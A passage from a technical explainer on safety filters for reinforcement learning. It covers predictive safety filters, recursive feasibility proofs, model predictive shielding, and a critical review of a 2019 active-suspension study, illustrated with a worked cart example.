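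If the minimum is zero, the proposed action begins a valid plan, and the supervisor executes that action unchanged. Otherwise, it executes u₀, the nearest action that begins a valid plan. At the next step it plans again from the new state, so it seldom carries out a whole plan. The plan can be useless for the agent's task, because its purpose is to prove that a safe way out exists.

When N = 1 and T is the maximal safe set, this is the projection from the first section. A longer horizon lets the designer use a much smaller T.

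### Why the next problem also has a solution

Suppose the problem has a solution now, with actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} and predicted states x₀, …, x_N. The supervisor executes u₀. Since the model is exact, the system arrives at x₁. The supervisor can then build a plan for the new problem from the old one:

u₁, u₂, …, u_{N−1}, ũ.

The supervisor drops the action it has just executed from the old plan and adds one backup action ũ at the end. The other actions and the states x₁ to x_{N−1} come from the old plan, so they respect the limits. The old plan's final state, x_N, lies in T, which the designer chose so that every constraint holds there. The new plan must also end in T. If T is control invariant, some allowed action keeps the state in T, and the supervisor uses that action as ũ. This is the only step of the proof that uses the invariance of T.

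The same argument applies at each later step, so the problem is recursively feasible. Because the agent's proposal appears only in the objective, it can change which plan the supervisor chooses but cannot make the plan just constructed infeasible. The proof also does not require the old plan to be optimal, so it establishes the stronger kind of recursive feasibility, which holds after any feasible plan, optimal or not.

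The states in which the problem has a solution therefore form a safe set, although nobody has computed it. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) describes the filter as an "enhancement mechanism for invariant sets". Expanding T backwards N times, as in the previous section, would give the same set, but the predictive filter only checks whether the current state belongs to it.

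Searching for a plan at every step shifts the effort from computing sets in advance to optimising during operation, as Schoellig and colleagues put it. For a system with six state variables and two actions, a 20-step plan takes 40 numbers, compared with a trillion values for the grid mentioned earlier. If the model is linear and the constraints and terminal set are polytopes, the problem is a quadratic programme, which solvers handle quickly and reliably. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes out this programme in standard form. For nonlinear dynamics the problem is generally not convex, and a solver may fail to find a plan even though one exists. A careful implementation therefore stores the previous plan, whose remainder is guaranteed by the proof to be still valid once one backup action is added.

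### The cart with different horizons

The cart is again at p = 3, v = 2, and T contains the resting states with p ≤ 10. A short horizon is safe but makes the supervisor too cautious:

| Horizon | Largest action allowed | Plan for that action | Cart stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1, −1 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0, −1, −1 | 8 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 2/3, −1, −1, −2/3 | 10 |

With two steps, the cart must brake fully at once, because its speed is 2 and its brakes remove at most 1 per step. With three steps, it can coast first. With four steps, it would have time to stop even after a push of +1, but the wall limits the push to 2/3. The maximal safe set gives the same limit, so a longer horizon changes nothing in this state.

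The horizon length does matter at higher speeds. The cart must be able to stop within the N − 1 steps that remain after the executed action, so its next speed can't exceed N − 1. A supervisor with horizon 4 would limit the cart to a speed of 3 even a thousand units from the wall. If the task needs more speed, the designer must lengthen the horizon or enlarge T.

The plan for horizon 4 also illustrates the proof. After the cart executes the first action, 2/3, the rest of the plan is −1, −1, −2/3, and the added backup action is 0, which keeps the cart at rest at p = 10.

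Suppose the designer drops the terminal set and requires only that the planned positions, including the last, be at most 10. With a horizon of 2, the action must then satisfy p + 2v + u ≤ 10, the same inequality as for the faulty barrier function at the end of the previous section. The supervisor therefore accepts the push of +1 at p = 3, v = 2. It still finds a solution one step later, but none exists the step after that.

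In general, a planner without a terminal set can miss an unavoidable crash that lies beyond its horizon, just as a backward recursion can if it stops too early. Its horizon must therefore be long enough to reveal every such crash. With an invariant terminal set, the planner is safe at any horizon.

Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021) check an even shorter future in *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*. Their supervisor learns a linear model during operation and requires only that the next state be safe with a chosen probability. Their theorem assumes that the supervisor's problem has a solution, so it bounds the risk of the next step but does not guarantee that the supervisor will always have an action to execute. They note that planning further ahead makes a solution more likely, and leave recursive feasibility to future research.

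### Finding and enlarging a terminal set

For a cart, standstill is an obvious terminal set. For other systems, *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) gives a recipe. The designer approximates the dynamics near a resting point by a linear model, then computes a linear controller and an ellipsoid in which that controller keeps the state. An optimiser then searches the ellipsoid for a state from which the true, nonlinear dynamics would leave it. If it finds one, the designer shrinks the ellipsoid and repeats the search. The search proves that the state stays inside only if the optimiser finds the worst state in the whole ellipsoid, and on nonlinear problems optimisers often stop at a local worst case. The paper recommends starting the search from many random points, which makes missing such a state unlikely but still possible.

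A terminal set can also go out of date. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the set depends on where the obstacles are, so a set computed for one environment may be invalid in another. If someone moves the cart's wall to p = 8, a plan that ends at rest at p = 9 no longer proves that the cart is safe. The robot then needs a new terminal set while operating.

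The terminal set T doesn't have to be invariant. In their 2018 paper on nonlinear systems, Wabersich and Zeilinger require only a known controller that satisfies every constraint forever once the system has entered T, even if the state later leaves T. Without invariance, the proof above fails at its last step because there may be no action ũ that keeps the state in T, and the problem can become infeasible.

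They solve this by shortening the horizon. If no plan of N steps exists, the rest of the old plan still reaches T in N − 1 steps, so the supervisor solves the same problem with horizon N − 1. If the full problem has no solution at the next step either, the supervisor uses N − 2, and so on. When the horizon reaches zero, the system is in T and the known controller takes over. At every step the supervisor tries the full horizon first, and returns to normal operation if that succeeds.

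For example, let T contain the states with v = 2 and p ≤ 7. They are safe because full braking from speed 2 takes three units. But T is not invariant, because a cart at p = 7, v = 2 will be at p = 9 one step later. With horizon 2, a cart that starts at p = 3, v = 2 goes through the following steps if the agent always proposes +1:

| Position | Speed | Horizon with a solution | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
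| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | none needed, cart is in T | −1 (known controller) |
| 9 | 1 | none | −1 (known controller) |
| 10 | 0 | none | 0 (known controller) |

The cart never passes the wall, but it now stands at p = 10, where no two-step plan leads back to T. The known controller keeps it there, so the agent never regains control. The guarantee covers only the constraints. The designer can return control to the agent with something like the returnable sets of Fang and colleagues, to which the controller always brings the system back.

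A companion paper, *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), covers linear systems with bounded disturbances. The supervisor plans for an undisturbed copy of the system, and a feedback controller pushes the real state back towards the plan, which keeps the difference between the two in a fixed set Ω. In a method called constraint tightening, the supervisor plans against limits that are stricter by the size of Ω, so the real system meets the true limits. If the terminal set is invariant for the undisturbed copy, the planning problem is recursively feasible under every allowed disturbance. If the terminal set is only safe, the supervisor falls back on the stored plan, with the feedback correction, instead of solving a shorter problem.

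That paper also shows how to enlarge the terminal set during operation. Whenever the problem has a solution, the present state is safe. Since the problem is convex, every state between such states is safe too, so the supervisor can add their convex hull to T. With a horizon of 2, this would gradually allow the cart to exceed a speed of 1, because a plan could end in a moving state that earlier plans have shown to be safe. In a simulated mass on a spring, with a horizon of 10, the terminal set grew from Ω alone to a significant part of the state space within 115 steps. The method does not directly apply to problems with obstacles, since an obstacle may lie between two safe states.

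### Simulating a single backup controller

Searching over all plans takes a lot of computation for nonlinear systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids the search by fixing a backup controller in advance. A state is *recoverable* if this controller takes the system from that state into an invariant set within N steps without violating a constraint. The supervisor predicts the state that would follow the proposed action and simulates the backup controller from it. If the predicted state is recoverable, the supervisor executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the backup controller's action for the current state.

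The proof is by induction and assumes that the present state is recoverable. If the supervisor accepts the proposal, the next state is recoverable because the supervisor has just checked this by simulation. If the supervisor rejects the proposal, the system takes one step along the backup trajectory that made the present state recoverable. The rest of that trajectory leads into the invariant set, so the next state is also recoverable. If the system is already in the invariant set, the backup controller keeps it there. The system starts in a recoverable state, so every later state is recoverable and therefore safe. The proof has the same structure as the old-plan argument but uses a simulated trajectory instead of an optimised plan.

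The computation per step grows in proportion to N. Bastani also points out that the simulation can safely run out of time, because the supervisor can treat an unfinished check as a failed one and execute the backup action.

The backup controller has two parts, one that drives the system towards a resting point and one that holds it there. For a car, the first part can be hard braking. Where no such simple option exists, Bastani trains the first part by reinforcement learning. Poor training leaves fewer states recoverable but does not endanger the system, because the supervisor simulates this part before relying on it. The second part needs a safety proof, because the simulation ends when the state enters the invariant set.

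Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole while moving slowly to the right. The pole had to stay within 0.15 radians of vertical. The learned policy was trained on runs of 200 steps and was safe at that length without a supervisor. On runs of 1,000 steps, it spent almost no time in safe states without the supervisor but stayed safe throughout with it. A supervisor without the first part of the backup controller was also safe, but the cart hardly moved. The invariant regions came from a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, so the guarantee does not strictly cover this example, as Bastani acknowledges for such approximations.

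A fixed backup controller can make the supervisor more cautious in two ways: by rejecting more proposals, and by replacing them with worse actions. Both effects appear when the agent proposes +1 at p = 3, v = 2:

| Supervisor | Largest proposal accepted | Action executed instead of +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive filter, horizon 4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Shielding, backup brakes at up to 1 | 2/3 | −1 |
| Shielding, backup brakes at up to 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

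Full braking is the best possible backup for this cart, so shielding with full braking accepts the same proposals as the predictive filter. But when shielding rejects a proposal, it brakes fully, even though a slightly weaker push would have been safe. With the gentler backup controller, it also rejects some safe pushes.

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, improve the actions that replace a rejected proposal. A planner looks for the sequence of actions that earns the most reward while passing only through recoverable states. A robot heading for an obstacle can then steer around it instead of stopping. On 13 simulated tasks, the trained agents triggered the supervisor 76% less often than with ordinary shielding and earned 29% higher returns. The planner's computation grows exponentially with the number of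 steps it looks ahead, which uses up some of the computing time that shielding saves. The test for accepting a proposal stays the same, so a poor backup controller still causes needless rejections.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) traces those rejections to the supervisor checking the backup manoeuvre, not what the agent would do next. Suppose the agent at p = 3, v = 2 is going to push by 2/3 and then brake to a stop at the wall. Shielding with the gentle backup controller rejects the push, because braking at 0.5 from the next state would take the cart past 10. A method called gatekeeper would accept it, because it simulates the agent's policy for several steps before switching to the backup controller, and looks for the latest switch that is still safe. Shielding is the special case of gatekeeper in which the switch comes after one step, and Kim and colleagues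 prove that gatekeeper leaves the agent's action unchanged wherever shielding does. The advantage depends on predicting the agent's later actions, which is difficult while the agent is exploring at random.

### When a shock leaves no solution

All these proofs assume that the system stays in states that the model and the disturbance bound allow. If a gust stronger than any the designer considered pushes the cart from p = 5, v = 2 to p = 5, v = 3, no plan satisfies the constraints, and the predictive filter has no action to execute. Shielding still runs its backup controller, but without a guarantee.

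The standard repair is to soften the constraints with *slack variables*. A slack variable ξ_i ≥ 0 is the amount by which the plan may exceed a limit i steps ahead, so the cart's constraint becomes p_i ≤ 10 + ξ_i. The terminal condition gets a slack variable too. The supervisor first finds the smallest total slack for which a plan exists, then solves its usual problem with those relaxed limits. Whenever the original problem has a solution, the slack is zero and the result is the same as before. Schoellig and colleagues describe a single-optimisation version that adds a penalty on the slack to the objective. In convex problems, a large enough linear penalty ensures that the plan exceeds a limit only when no plan can meet them all.

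Softening always produces an action, but Wabersich and Zeilinger show in their 2021 paper that it does not guarantee recovery. Suppose p = 10 is a limit the cart can physically cross, such as a line on the floor, and the cart has come to rest at p = 11. With a horizon of 1, its next position is 11 whatever it does, and any movement would add slack by violating the standstill condition. The action with the least slack is therefore u = 0, so the cart stays at p = 11 forever. A horizon of 2 would bring it back to the limit, but for a more complicated system the designer cannot easily tell how long a horizon is enough.

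Their solution changes the slack calculation in two ways. First, it makes the limits stricter further into the plan. For the cart, the limit i steps ahead could be 10 − 0.1i. If the plan puts the cart at p = 11 three steps from now, the limit is 9.7 and the slack is 1.3. One step later, that position is only two steps away, so its limit is 9.8 and the slack falls to 1.2. Reusing the old plan therefore reduces the total slack, which might stay the same if every step had the same limit.

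The second change concerns plans that cannot reach the terminal set in time. The slack at the end of the plan is now the value of a control barrier function. From every state in a region around the terminal set, some allowed action must be able to lower this value. (The sign convention is reversed from earlier, so a positive value now means the state is outside the set.) For the cart at p = 11, a suitable function combines position and speed, so its value falls as soon as the cart starts to roll back.

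Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, with both changes and enough weight on the slack at the end, the smallest total slack is a control barrier function. It is zero in a slightly reduced version of the filter's safe set. Outside that set, but within a larger recovery region, it falls at every step, and the system converges back to the set if no further shock occurs. The total includes the present violation, so no later violation can exceed the total calculated just after the shock.

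They tested the method on a simulated car that had to stay within 2 metres of a centre line at about 5 m/s. The supervisor planned 50 steps of 0.05 seconds ahead. Every simulated run from the extremes of the recovery region returned to the safe set. A guaranteed return is useful when the limit is a lane marking or a temperature. But if p = 10 is a brick wall, the cart cannot avoid hitting it once the gust has raised its speed to 3 at p = 5, and the supervisor can only reduce the impact speed.

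## A complete design from 2019: learning to control a car's suspension

The active-suspension study by Li, Chu and Kalabić combines a stored set with a search for a plan. Before training, the designer computes a set of states paired with plans. During training, a small optimisation checks whether any plan in the set begins with the agent's proposed action. For rejected actions, the study also covers which action the system receives instead, what reward the agent gets, and what goes into its memory.

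### The suspension and its limits

An active suspension has an actuator between the car's body and its wheel that can push the two apart or pull them together. Engineers often model a single corner of the car. In this quarter-car model, a mass M stands for the body and a mass m for the wheel, with a spring (stiffness k) and a damper (coefficient c) between them. The tyre is a second spring and damper, kₜ and cₜ, between the wheel and the road. Four numbers describe the state:

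- x₁, the suspension travel, which is the distance between body and wheel
- x₂, the vertical speed of the body
- x₃, the tyre deflection, which is the distance between wheel and road
- x₄, the vertical speed of the wheel

Both distances count from their values at rest. If F is the actuator's force, w the vertical speed of the road surface under the tyre, and a dot marks a rate of change, then

ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₄

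M ẋ₂ = −k x₁ − c(x₂ − x₄) + F

ẋ₃ = x₄ − w

m ẋ₄ = k x₁ + c(x₂ − x₄) − kₜ x₃ − cₜ(x₄ − w) − F.

The "car" is in fact a teaching rig, in which three plates on steel shafts represent the body, the wheel and the road. Quanser's *Active Suspension Datasheet* (2017) gives its height as 61 centimetres and its mass as 15 kilograms. Li and colleagues simulated this rig with the following limits, here in SI units:

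| Quantity | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension travel x₁ | −1 to 0.015 m | Mechanical design |
| Body acceleration ẋ₂ | −2 to 2 m/s² | Ride comfort |
| Tyre deflection x₃ | at least −0.015 m | Road handling, mechanical design |
| Force F | −10 to 10 N | Actuator |

The lower limit on suspension travel is probably a misprint, since no part of a 61-centimetre rig can move by a metre. Unlike with the cart's wall, a bad action can break the limit on body acceleration in the same step, because the force affects acceleration directly.

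The agent does not control the whole force. Underneath it runs an ordinary controller, which the study calls the nominal controller, and the agent adds an adjustment u:

F = −Kx + u.

The matrix K comes from the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method that here minimises the accumulated value of 10x₁² + x₃² + 0.001F². With u = 0 the suspension settles after every bump, but this formula does not include the limits.

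### A set of states with plans

A plan consists of N adjustments, u₀ to u_{N−1}. After the last one, the adjustment is zero and the nominal controller works alone. The designer stacks the state and the plan into one long vector,

X = (x, u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}),

and writes down how it changes in one step. The state moves according to the model under u₀, each remaining adjustment moves one place forward, and a zero fills the last place. No choice of action remains in this rule, so the designer can compute its maximal output-admissible set in the same way as for the Generalized Action Governor. The result, P, contains every combination of state and plan that keeps all limits from now on.

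If the model is exact, the shift makes the test recursively feasible by the same old-plan argument as for the predictive filter, with zero as the backup action. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026) traces such shifted command sequences in reference governors to 1997. The designer does not have to find a terminal set separately, because P already requires every plan to end in a state that the nominal controller can handle alone.

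The simulated road adds two disturbances: Gaussian noise, and jumps that represent potholes and speed bumps. Li and colleagues handle the noise with constraint tightening. They compute an ellipsoid that contains the error of the prediction k steps ahead with probability β, and require the predicted values to stay inside the limits by that margin. *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor* (2020) does a similar calculation. The spread of the error approaches a fixed size as k grows, because the nominal controller keeps the system stable. Each future step still adds its own inequalities, and in general no finite number of them describes the safe set exactly, so the designer has to use a close approximation.

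The set allows for the worst jump disturbance up to a size j_max, but only during steps 0 to N_j of each prediction. It assumes no further jumps after that.

### Where recursive feasibility fails

The shift argument requires the same disturbance bound at every predicted step, but the supervisor allows for jumps only in the first steps of each prediction. At the next time step, the new prediction allows for a jump later than any the old plan was tested against, so the old plan may fail the new test.

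In the cart example, the failure takes two steps. Suppose the designer allows for a gust of up to 0.5 in the coming step and none afterwards. At p = 3, v = 2, the supervisor then accepts any action up to 1/6. The agent pushes by 1/6, the gust comes, and the cart arrives at p = 5 with v = 8/3. Without another gust, full braking would only just keep it from passing the wall. But the supervisor now allows for another gust, and no plan can keep the cart from passing the wall if that gust comes. Even with full braking, the cart would pass p = 11. With a constant bound of 0.5, the supervisor would have made the cart brake by at least 1/2 at the start.

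Li and colleagues concede that, in theory, the shrinking bound "does not make sense", because only a constant bound protects against repeated worst cases. They defend it as practical when jumps are rare enough for the effect of one to die away before the next. That is a reasonable engineering assumption on a smooth road with a few potholes, but it makes the guarantee depend on the spacing of the jumps, which the supervisor does not check.

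Gaussian noise causes a separate problem because it has no largest value. However wide the margin, a large enough shock will eventually push the system to a state from which no plan passes the test. In *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025) conclude that no planner can guarantee recursive feasibility under such noise if it starts each plan from the measured state. Some planners avoid this by starting from a fictitious state. Fiacchini and colleagues compare that to driving on with a flat tyre because, before the puncture, it would probably have lasted the journey. Their own planner relaxes the limits when no plan can meet them.

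The 2019 algorithm has no such step. If no plan exists for the current state, the algorithm has no safe action to substitute, and its pseudo-code does not cover the case. The probability β also applies to each predicted step separately, which is a weaker guarantee than a probability β of completing a whole drive safely.

### The effort needed to stay safe

To test a proposed adjustment a in state x, the supervisor looks for the rest of the plan, U = (u₁, …, u_{N−1}), and solves

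E(x, a) = minimum of |u₁| + … + |u_{N−1}|, subject to (x, a, U) being in P.

The state and the proposal are known numbers, and P is a list of linear inequalities. The solver can handle the absolute values by replacing each |uᵢ| with a new variable sᵢ, where −sᵢ ≤ uᵢ ≤ sᵢ, and minimising the sum of the sᵢ. The test is therefore a linear program, one of the easiest kinds of optimisation problem to solve. Li and colleagues expected it to need less computing power than earlier supervisors, but they reported no computing times.

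If the program has no solution, the supervisor rejects the proposed action. Otherwise, the minimum E is the least total adjustment still needed after that action to keep the system within its limits. E is zero when the nominal controller can keep the system within those limits without adjustment.

For the cart, imagine a nominal controller that does nothing. The least future effort is then the total braking that brings the cart to rest. At p = 3, v = 2, this is 2 + a:

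| Proposed action | Effort E |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 8/3 |
| +1 | no solution |

The agent's reward uses this number:

r = −c − αE if the proposal is admissible, and r = −100 otherwise.

Here c is the ordinary cost, which for the suspension measures body acceleration, and α weights the effort term. An agent that learns only from rejections gets no signal until it crosses the boundary of the set. The effort term rises before the agent reaches the boundary, so the agent can learn which way the boundary lies from actions that the supervisor accepted. However, the term also penalizes safe manoeuvres that will need correcting later. With a large α, the agent will avoid these even when they would make the ride more comfortable.

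The penalty of 100 for a rejected proposal is more than four times the size of the average return from an entire drive. In the later tests, drives of 500 steps had average returns between −16 and −24.

### A random replacement

In Li and colleagues' algorithm, the supervisor draws a plan at random from those that P allows in the current state and executes the plan's first action, although they write that it finds the closest safe action by projection. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), which classifies 47 studies by how they change unsafe actions, therefore lists this one under replacement, not projection.

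The random draw uses *hit-and-run sampling*. It starts from a plan in the set, picks a random direction, and finds how far it can move along that line without leaving the set. It then jumps to a random point within that distance and repeats from there. *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* (Zhang, 2026) analyses the standard version, which draws the new point from the whole stretch of the line inside the set, on both sides of the current point. After many repetitions, the chance of landing in any part of the set is proportional to that part's volume.

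The formulas in the 2019 paper use only one side of the line, which changes the long-run distribution of the draws. If the plan is a single number between 0 and 1, each jump goes to a random point between the current position and one of the two ends, with either end equally likely. The long-run density is then proportional to 1/√(y(1 − y)), which is highest near the ends. Two thirds of the draws fall in the first or last quarter of the interval, compared with half for a uniform draw. The study's code may have used the standard version. Either way, every point lies in the set, so the error would affect exploration but not safety.

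With too few repetitions, the replacement will resemble the plan the sampler started from. Zhang proves that the number needed grows roughly with the square of the dimension for a set that spreads equally in all directions, provided that the starting point is random and well spread. Long, thin sets need more repetitions (*Novel Matrix Hit and Run for Sampling Polytopes and Its GPU Implementation*, 2021). Li and colleagues start from a single plan and stop after a fixed number of repetitions, but they do not report that number.

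Even a perfect sampler would tend to produce cautious actions, because it draws whole plans. At p = 3, v = 2, the cart must follow a push of 2/3 with two steps of full braking, so hardly any plans begin with that push. Many more begin with braking, which leaves the later actions free. A projection would change a proposed action of +1 to 2/3, but the random draw will usually give something much lower, possibly hard braking.

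Drawing at random is meant to show the agent a greater variety of safe actions, whereas projection would repeatedly show it the boundary. The study's abstract presents this as a way to preserve exploration efficiency. That is plausible, but the experiments do not test it because they include no agent trained with projection.

### An invented record for each rejected action

The learning algorithm is deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG, which trains two neural networks. One, the actor, chooses the action. The other, the critic, estimates the total future reward after an action. DDPG keeps a store of records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the critic learns by moving its estimate for the recorded action towards

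r + γ × (estimated value of the next state).

Because the supervisor lets only safe actions through, the store will contain no unsafe ones if it holds only executed actions. The critic then has no data on unsafe actions and may rate them highly. If it does, the agent will keep proposing them, which is harmless only while the supervisor is in place.

Li and colleagues therefore save two records after each rejection. One describes what happened, with the replacement action. The other is invented and combines the rejected action with a penalty of −100 and the state that the replacement action led to. Suppose the cart's agent proposes +1 at p = 3, v = 2, and the supervisor executes −0.4. The cart arrives at p = 5, v = 1.6. The invented record pairs +1 with p = 5, v = 1.6 and the penalty of −100, but +1 would actually have led to p = 5, v = 3 and an unavoidable crash.

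The invented record is accurate for an agent that always works under the supervisor, because proposing +1 does bring a penalty of 100 and lead to a safe state that the supervisor picked. The record is wrong for an agent that will later act alone, as the agents in this study did when they were tested. The critic learns that an unsafe action brings a penalty of 100 and that the drive then continues normally.

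The flaw probably does little harm in practice, because the penalty is several times larger than the value of any ordinary drive, so unsafe actions still rank below safe ones. With a smaller penalty, the safe next state could make a dangerous action look acceptable. A simple fix would be to end the invented record at the penalty, with no next state, so that the critic's target is exactly −100. Krasowski and colleagues list using both records as one of four ways to train a supervised agent.

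### Results in simulation

Li and colleagues trained two agents for 100 episodes of 500 steps each. The performance agent could adjust the force by up to 2 in either direction, and its effort penalty α was 0.2. The cautious agent could adjust it by at most 1, with α at 0.5, and its state included whether a jump had occurred in the last step. They also combined the two into a controller that follows the cautious agent just after a jump and the performance agent otherwise.

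They introduced the second agent because violations usually happened when several jumps came close together, and an agent that learns from average experience encounters few such clusters. Clustered jumps also violate the assumption behind the set.

For the final test they ran 500 episodes, with the same random roads for every controller and no supervisor. The averages cover only the episodes without a violation:

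| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Performance agent | 1.9% | −16.04 |
| Cautious agent | 0% | −24.01 |
| Combination | 0% | −23.14 |
| Nominal controller | 1.8% | −23.61 |

The safety result for the combination is fairly strong. The nominal controller broke a limit in nine episodes, and the combination broke none on the same nine roads, which is unlikely to be luck. However, the combination had the jump signal, which the nominal controller lacked. Zero violations in 500 episodes is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%.

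The performance agent learned much less about safety. Despite the penalties and the invented records, it violated limits about as often as the controller it was adjusting. (The printed 1.9% would be 9.5 episodes out of 500, so one of the numbers is slightly off.) During training, the researchers ran five test episodes after every five training episodes, and the performance agent showed no violations from the twentieth training episode on. But an agent that fails in 1.9% of episodes will pass a five-episode test about 91% of the time.

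The gain in comfort is hard to interpret. The combination's return is only 2% better than the nominal controller's, and the study gives no measure of spread for these averages. According to the reward formula, the returns would include the penalty for effort, which differed between the two agents, so they may not be comparable. The nominal controller was also an easy baseline to beat, because the formula used to derive K doesn't include body acceleration, the quantity the agents had to reduce.

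The combination kept only about a ninth of the performance agent's advantage over the cautious agent. If jumps were rare, the performance agent would have controlled the suspension most of the time, and the return should have been closer to −16. Either most of the discomfort comes right after jumps, or jumps were frequent. Frequent jumps would undermine the assumption behind the safe set, but the study does not report how often they occurred.

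These tests measure what the agents had learned once the supervisor was removed, not the supervisor itself. Evaluating the supervisor would require the number of violations during training, when it checked 50,000 steps per agent. Li and colleagues state in their introduction that no violations happened in training or validation, but they give no count for training. The performance agent's 1.9% contradicts the statement for validation, unless it refers only to the other two policies. They left tests on the physical rig to future work.

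This early result comes from one simulated system with four state variables. Later designs, such as the one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, execute the nearest safe action instead of a random one, keep the disturbance bound constant over time, and need no stabilising controller underneath the agent.

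## Training the agent through the supervisor

A supervisor keeps the system within its limits whatever the agent proposes, but it complicates learning because, when it replaces an action, the agent observes the result of an action it did not propose. The suspension study replaced rejected actions with randomly chosen ones, stored an invented record for each rejection and removed the supervisor before testing. Other designs handle these steps differently, which affects how well the agent learns and whether it can later operate without the supervisor.

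### Which action to execute instead

When a proposal fails the test, the supervisor can switch to a backup controller, project the proposal onto the nearest safe action, or draw a safe action at random. Alternatively, the designer can make unsafe proposals impossible, which Krasowski and colleagues call action masking. If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, masking strikes out the unsafe ones. For continuous actions, they rescale the agent's range to fit the safe one. At p = 3, v = 2, the cart's safe actions run from −1 to 2/3, so a proposal a becomes

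u = −1 + (5/6)(a + 1).

A proposal of +1 then becomes 2/3, and a proposal of 0 becomes −1/6.

Early in training, an agent may propose every action between −1 and 1 with equal probability. One proposal in six is then unsafe, and the replacement rule determines what the agent experiences:

| Rule | Executed instead of +1 | Executed actions when proposals are random |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to full braking | −1 | One in six is full braking |
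| Projection | 2/3 | One in six is exactly 2/3 |
| Random safe action | Anything from −1 to 2/3 | All safe actions equally likely |
| Masking | 2/3 | All safe actions equally likely |

Projection therefore makes the agent try the action at the limit far more often than any action inside it. Krasowski and colleagues compared projection, random replacement and masking on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten repetitions of each. All three methods kept the system safe. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the highest average reward, and the supervisor intervened much less often. But the quadrotor's task was to hover at a point inside the safe set, so a random safe action probably reduced the reward only slightly. Random replacement should do worse in a task whose best actions lie at the limit, such as driving a fast lap.

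Their survey also mentions two findings that favour the backup controller. Ceusters and colleagues found in a study of power systems that switching to the backup worked better than drawing a random safe action. Fisac and colleagues argued that when the real dynamics are uncertain, the action that leads furthest from danger performs better than the nearest safe one.

Masking avoids corrections, but it requires the set of safe actions to have a particular shape. The version by Krasowski and colleagues requires a box with the same centre as the agent's full range of actions. At p = 3, v = 2, this would allow only actions from −2/3 to 2/3, which rules out hard braking. At p = 5, v = 8/3, full braking is the only safe action, so no such box exists.

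*Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (Richter, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) removes the condition on the centre. Its algorithm finds a point inside the safe set and rescales the proposal along the line from that point, so that proposals and safe actions correspond one to one. The set must be convex and have an interior, which still excludes the cart's state with a single safe action. In simulated robot table tennis, the agent sets parameters for a planner that moves the robot's arm. It learned from fewer samples and played better than other combinations of reinforcement learning and predictive control.

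### What to record

Suppose the cart's agent proposes +1 at p = 3, v = 2, and the supervisor executes 2/3, which earns a reward r. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this step for the learning algorithm:

| Option | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | +1 | r |
| Proposed action with a penalty | +1 | r minus the penalty |
| Executed action | 2/3 | r |
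| Both | +1 and 2/3, in separate records | r minus the penalty for +1, r for 2/3 |

Storing the executed action accurately records how the cart behaves. It suits off-policy algorithms such as DDPG, which can learn from actions from any source. On-policy algorithms assume that the current policy chose every recorded action, so they need the proposed action instead. However, if the store contains only executed actions, the critic learns nothing about unsafe ones, so the suspension study added its invented records.

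The penalty can be a fixed amount or grow with the correction. A common choice is

penalty = w (u_agent − u)²,

where u is the executed action and w a weight set by the designer. With w = 1, the cart's agent pays 1/9 for proposing +1. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, report that agents with a growing penalty often outperformed those with a fixed one or none in earlier work. According to them, Federico Pizarro Bejarano, Lukas Brunke and Angela Schoellig confirmed this in 2025 in experiments with real quadrotors.

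In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both projection and random replacement. Agents trained with the penalty outperformed the average of the agents trained without a supervisor. Storing the executed action, alone or together with the proposal, helped only with projection and reduced the reward with random replacement.

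### Proposals that all have the same effect

Without a penalty, the learner cannot tell many of the unsafe proposals apart. In DDPG and similar algorithms, the actor shifts its proposals in the direction in which Q, the critic's estimate, rises. Suppose the best action at p = 3, v = 2 is 0.2, and Q is minus the squared distance between the executed action and 0.2. Under projection, the critic then faces the following values:

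| Proposal | Executed action | Q | Slope of Q | Slope with penalty, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.09 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | 2/3 | −0.22 | 0 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 2/3 | −0.22 | 0 | −0.67 |

Every proposal from 2/3 to 1 produces the same executed action, next state and reward, so Q is flat there, and an agent that proposes 1 gets no gradient toward a smaller proposal. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. When an action has several components, only part of the gradient disappears. If a robot moving in two dimensions reaches a straight boundary, projection removes its motion across the boundary, but the agent can still learn how to move along it. At a corner, where two limits apply at once, the gradient may disappear in both directions.

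The penalty restores a slope, but a squared penalty weakens as the proposal approaches 2/3. With an exact critic, the penalty would bring the proposals down to the limit but not below it. A neural network usually rounds off the sharp bend in Q there, which should help the actor move on towards 0.2.

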